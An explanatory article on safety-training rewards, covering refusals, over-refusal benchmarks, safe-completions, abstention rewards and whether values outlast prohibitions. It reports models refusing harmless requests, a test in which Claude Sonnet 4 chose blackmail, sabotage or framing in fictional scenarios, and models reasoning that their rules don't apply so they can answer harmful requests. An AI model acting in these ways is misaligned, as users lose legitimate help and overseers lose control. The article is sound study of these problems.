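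## What happens when safety training rewards a safe alternative?

When a penalty makes a wrong answer to a math problem less likely, a right answer can take its place. A request for bomb-making instructions has no right answer in that sense, so developers have to decide what the model should write instead, and they have traditionally chosen a refusal.

### Why refusing is an easy way out

Suppose safety training gives a reward of −1 to any response that a judge marks as harmful and 0 to everything else. On a question about household chemicals, the judge might mark 5% of detailed answers as harmful, 1% of vague two-line answers and no refusals. The expected rewards are −0.05, −0.01 and 0, so refusing has the highest expected reward. Answering can never earn more than refusing, even when the question is harmless.

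Subtracting a group average doesn't make the training signal favor useful replies over refusals. If the judge deducts 1 point from one answer in a group of eight, each of the other seven gets an advantage of +0.125, whether it is a refusal or a useful reply. Developers therefore also train models to be helpful, and the result depends partly on how far refusals spread from dangerous requests to ones that only resemble them.

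Most refusal training doesn't rely on penalties alone. Developers often train a model to imitate refusals of dangerous requests, which reinforces an alternative to the harmful answer, much as a therapist does in differential reinforcement of alternative behavior (DRA). However, a model can use a refusal to respond to any request, including harmless ones.

The wording of refusals in the training data affects how much a model's refusals spread to harmless questions. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They divided each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason after it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its harmless questions come from XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming wording, and its harmful requests come from two other sets.

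| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 2% on both sets |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2–6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4–5% |

When Kim and Kim asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on full refusals declined and recommended caution when handling balloons. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

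The stock sentence is nearly the same for every dangerous request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a phrase like "blow up" appears, whereas a reason has to fit the request. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of the refusal to the end also helped, raising the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%. The improvements came with a small increase in harmful answers.

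### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

The answer depends heavily on the test. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with thousands of prompts (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models answered nearly all the harmless questions in the older test sets. One of these sets, XSTest, dates from 2023, so developers have had time to fix the problems it exposes.

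Models can do worse on specialist questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. The tasks came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% for one model to 94.6% for another. A third of the tasks involved ordinary human proteins, so the second model must have refused most of those too.

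A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell risky prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, which here is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

Not all of these figures can be attributed to training, because providers also run filters that block a request regardless of what the model would have written. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals were caused by how they accessed the models rather than by the models themselves. Jordan counted filter blocks separately.

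### Does safety training cost reasoning ability?

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training on a dataset of direct refusals lowered the reasoning accuracy of two models by 15.2 and 14.6 percentage points. Training on another safety dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. *SAVeR²* (2026) also uses the term "safety tax", which it defines as the drop in reasoning performance from the same model's level before safety training. It proposes avoiding this drop with rewards that a program can check.

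These losses are poor evidence against penalties, because they came from training models to imitate examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes them to the examples, which usually come from people or other models and differ from what the model being trained would write. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the direct-refusal dataset and 21.2% for another, while the models stayed about as safe. Reasoning also suffered more when the examples were further from the model's own output. In unlearning, too, replacing answers with "I don't know" worked less well than replacing them with false answers closer to what the model would have said.

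The loss doesn't always appear. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. Accuracy on science questions and instruction-following tests fell after the first stage of training but had returned close to its original level by the end. The later stages also included mathematics and programming problems, which may explain the recovery. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the Llama models averaged between 53.3% and 54.1% on six tests of general ability whichever refusals they had learned, so reducing needless refusals had little effect on their scores.

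### Grading the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach, which it had used to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intentions, which are often unclear. When they asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, for technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance, it answered in full, but it refused when they asked for the same details in more suspicious wording.

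GPT-5 partly answered the first version. It declined to give the electrical figures or calculations, but named the relevant fire-safety standards and recommended the manufacturer's data sheets and certified equipment. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

Safe-completion training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning follows. One grader scores each answer's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

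$$r = h \times s$$

Multiplying the two scores gives zero to both a fully helpful but dangerous answer and a safe but useless one. Adding them would give each answer a 1.

The scores below are invented. The last two columns show each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the four answers. The first of these columns uses the product as the reward, and the second uses a reward that counts only harm (*s* − 1).

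| Answer | *h* | *s* | *h* × *s* | Advantage, product | Advantage, harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.625 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.175 | +0.375 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.325 | +0.375 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

With the harm-only reward, training reinforces the bare refusal and the useful guidance equally. With the product, training penalises the refusal, even though it is perfectly safe, because the model has also produced a better answer. The last row shows a weakness of the product, since a helpful but slightly unsafe answer beats a bare refusal. The result therefore depends heavily on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline cases.

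Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by using each to train one of two otherwise matched models. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
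| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

An automated grader scored the models on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. The safe-completion model was safer than its matched counterpart on requests with unclear intent and about as safe overall on the others, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain was to be expected, since the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and the training rewarded offering something more. The human reviewers' preferences are better evidence because the reviewers didn't use that scale.

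The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The comparison shows that a more useful alternative can be at least as safe. It doesn't show what happens with penalties alone, because both methods reward an alternative to the harmful answer. Later work has continued in this direction. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive suggestions.

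### What is "I don't know" worth?

Factual questions raise a similar problem. If training rewards right answers and treats everything else as wrong, guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives "I don't know" its own reward, between +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If "I don't know" earns *a*, abstaining is the better choice when:

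$$p < \frac{1+a}{2}$$

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and gave it retrieved documents to consult. They tried four values of *a*. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstaining pays if the chance of being right is below | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
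|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | never | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only 3.7 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points, but it also reduced right answers by 6.1 points. At +0.5, abstaining earns more reward than an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns on average.

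Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining, which gives the best score when they subtract the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones (37.2, against 34.7 for +0.5). But this score, like the reward, gives no credit for abstaining. If an abstention counted as half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher (51.6, against 49.2). The best reward for abstaining depends on how harmful a mistake is, and it would presumably be higher for medical advice than for trivia questions.

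The middle value affects training through the group average. If the model says "I don't know" once and gives three wrong answers, a reward of −1 for abstaining gives all four responses the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With a reward of 0, the average is −0.75, so the abstention gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. (GRPO then rescales these numbers.) Training discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a right answer discourages it, which isn't quite correct. With one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention still gets +0.25.

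Training a model to abstain on factual questions can also make it abstain on mathematics problems it could otherwise solve. In Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, an older method, the model attempts each training question 256 times. If it never succeeds, they label the question "I don't know", then train the model to imitate the labels. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the original model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it got 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%. Imitating the factual answers without any "I don't know" labels also cut accuracy, to 16.3%, so abstention wasn't the only cause. The model trained with the reward of 0 got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

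One likely reason for the difference is that R-Tuning fixes its labels at the start. A question labelled "I don't know" keeps that label even if the model later learns the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model would start answering correctly in some samples, and abstaining would lose its advantage as correct answers became more common.

### Do positive values last longer than prohibitions?

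Refusals and admissions of ignorance replace particular answers. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Alex Turner (2022) made a broader argument about what a trained AI comes to value. The argument is informal, and Turner says its central step rests on guesses and intuitions.

The argument rests on the assumption that training builds many learned tendencies, which Turner calls shards, each active in particular situations. Suppose developers penalise an AI whenever it kills someone in training, and it learns the tendency they want, which is to hold back when it is about to kill.

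Rewarding an action can also teach the steps that lead to it. A baby learns to drink juice that is right in front of it. Later it happens to turn towards some juice nearby, drinks it, and so learns to turn. Then it learns to cross the room for juice. Each new step leads to the same reward, and eventually the baby can plan how to get juice.

Turner thinks a prohibition can't grow in this way, because not killing someone doesn't create further opportunities to reinforce not killing. The prohibition stays simple while the AI's other aims become more sophisticated. If killing would serve one of those aims, the AI may find a plan in which the killing isn't obvious enough to trigger the prohibition, or one that weakens the prohibition. Turner therefore recommends training an AI to protect people instead of training it not to kill them.

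Several readers objected in the comments. One thought the key factor was how much the reward depends on the learner's choices. A baby that always carries a juice dispenser gets juice whatever it does, and a baby in a desert gets none, so neither would get better at seeking juice. Another pointed out that avoiding mouldy food can also take planning, such as throwing food out, shopping and cooking, but conceded that people soon master this, which leaves little more to reinforce.

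Another objection was that reward and penalty don't differ in principle, because only the difference in reward between two actions should matter. The reply was that this is true of the best possible policy, but a real learner's behaviour also depends on which tendencies training strengthened along the way. Current training methods that subtract a group average complicate both positions, because penalising an attempt in which the AI kills someone automatically reinforces the attempts in which it doesn't. This reinforces all the alternatives equally, so an AI that walked away would get as much reinforcement as one that called an ambulance.

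*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Turner. It argues that prohibitions are separate, checkable and finite, whereas people's preferences depend on context and can't be captured in a list. A model trained on preferences may therefore learn a superficial substitute, such as agreeing with the user. Each new prohibition, by contrast, rules out more bad answers, until almost anything left is acceptable.

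The firework question is a problem for this view because the danger of an answer depends on how much detail it gives, which no simple yes-or-no rule can settle. A bare refusal also breaks none of the prohibitions, however many there are. The paper concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training. The disagreement with Turner is also narrower than it looks, because prohibitions could be both easier to specify and less durable once learned.

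A direct test would train one model to protect people and another not to harm them, then put both under the same pressure. The closest experiments make different comparisons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant not taking such opportunities reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the data. These results favour teaching reasons over showing restraint alone, but they don't show whether training a model to protect people works better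 than training it not to harm them, since a prohibition can also come with reasons.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports another experiment, which changed the text a model first learned from. The model trained on the original text chose a misaligned action in 45% of test questions. Removing discussion of AI from the text reduced this to 31%, while adding made-up documents about AIs behaving well reduced it to 9%. Removing text isn't a penalty, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well penalizing misaligned actions would have worked.

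Khursheed and colleagues tested durability more directly. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to support America. They trained a model on each constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the three models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests on average, compared with 82% for a model that had learned no constitution. By the end the difference was small, and the rules derived from a value had lasted no better than the rules given without reasons.

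Among models trained on a constitution, 92% of harmful answers followed an argument that the model's rules didn't apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the other model. This looks like the evasion Turner predicted, but it was about as common with the value-based constitution as with the others. The experiment still isn't a fair test of Turner's proposal, because all three constitutions worded the rule about harm as a prohibition and the underlying value was loyalty to a country, not concern for people. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one model and trained it once on each constitution.

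Turner's essay doesn't mention animal training, and this debate draws little directly on it. One commenter saw a resemblance to advice on training animals and raising children, citing a review of psychologist Alan Kazdin's *The Everyday Parenting Toolkit*. The commenter suggested that if the analogy held, other methods from those fields might also work on AI.
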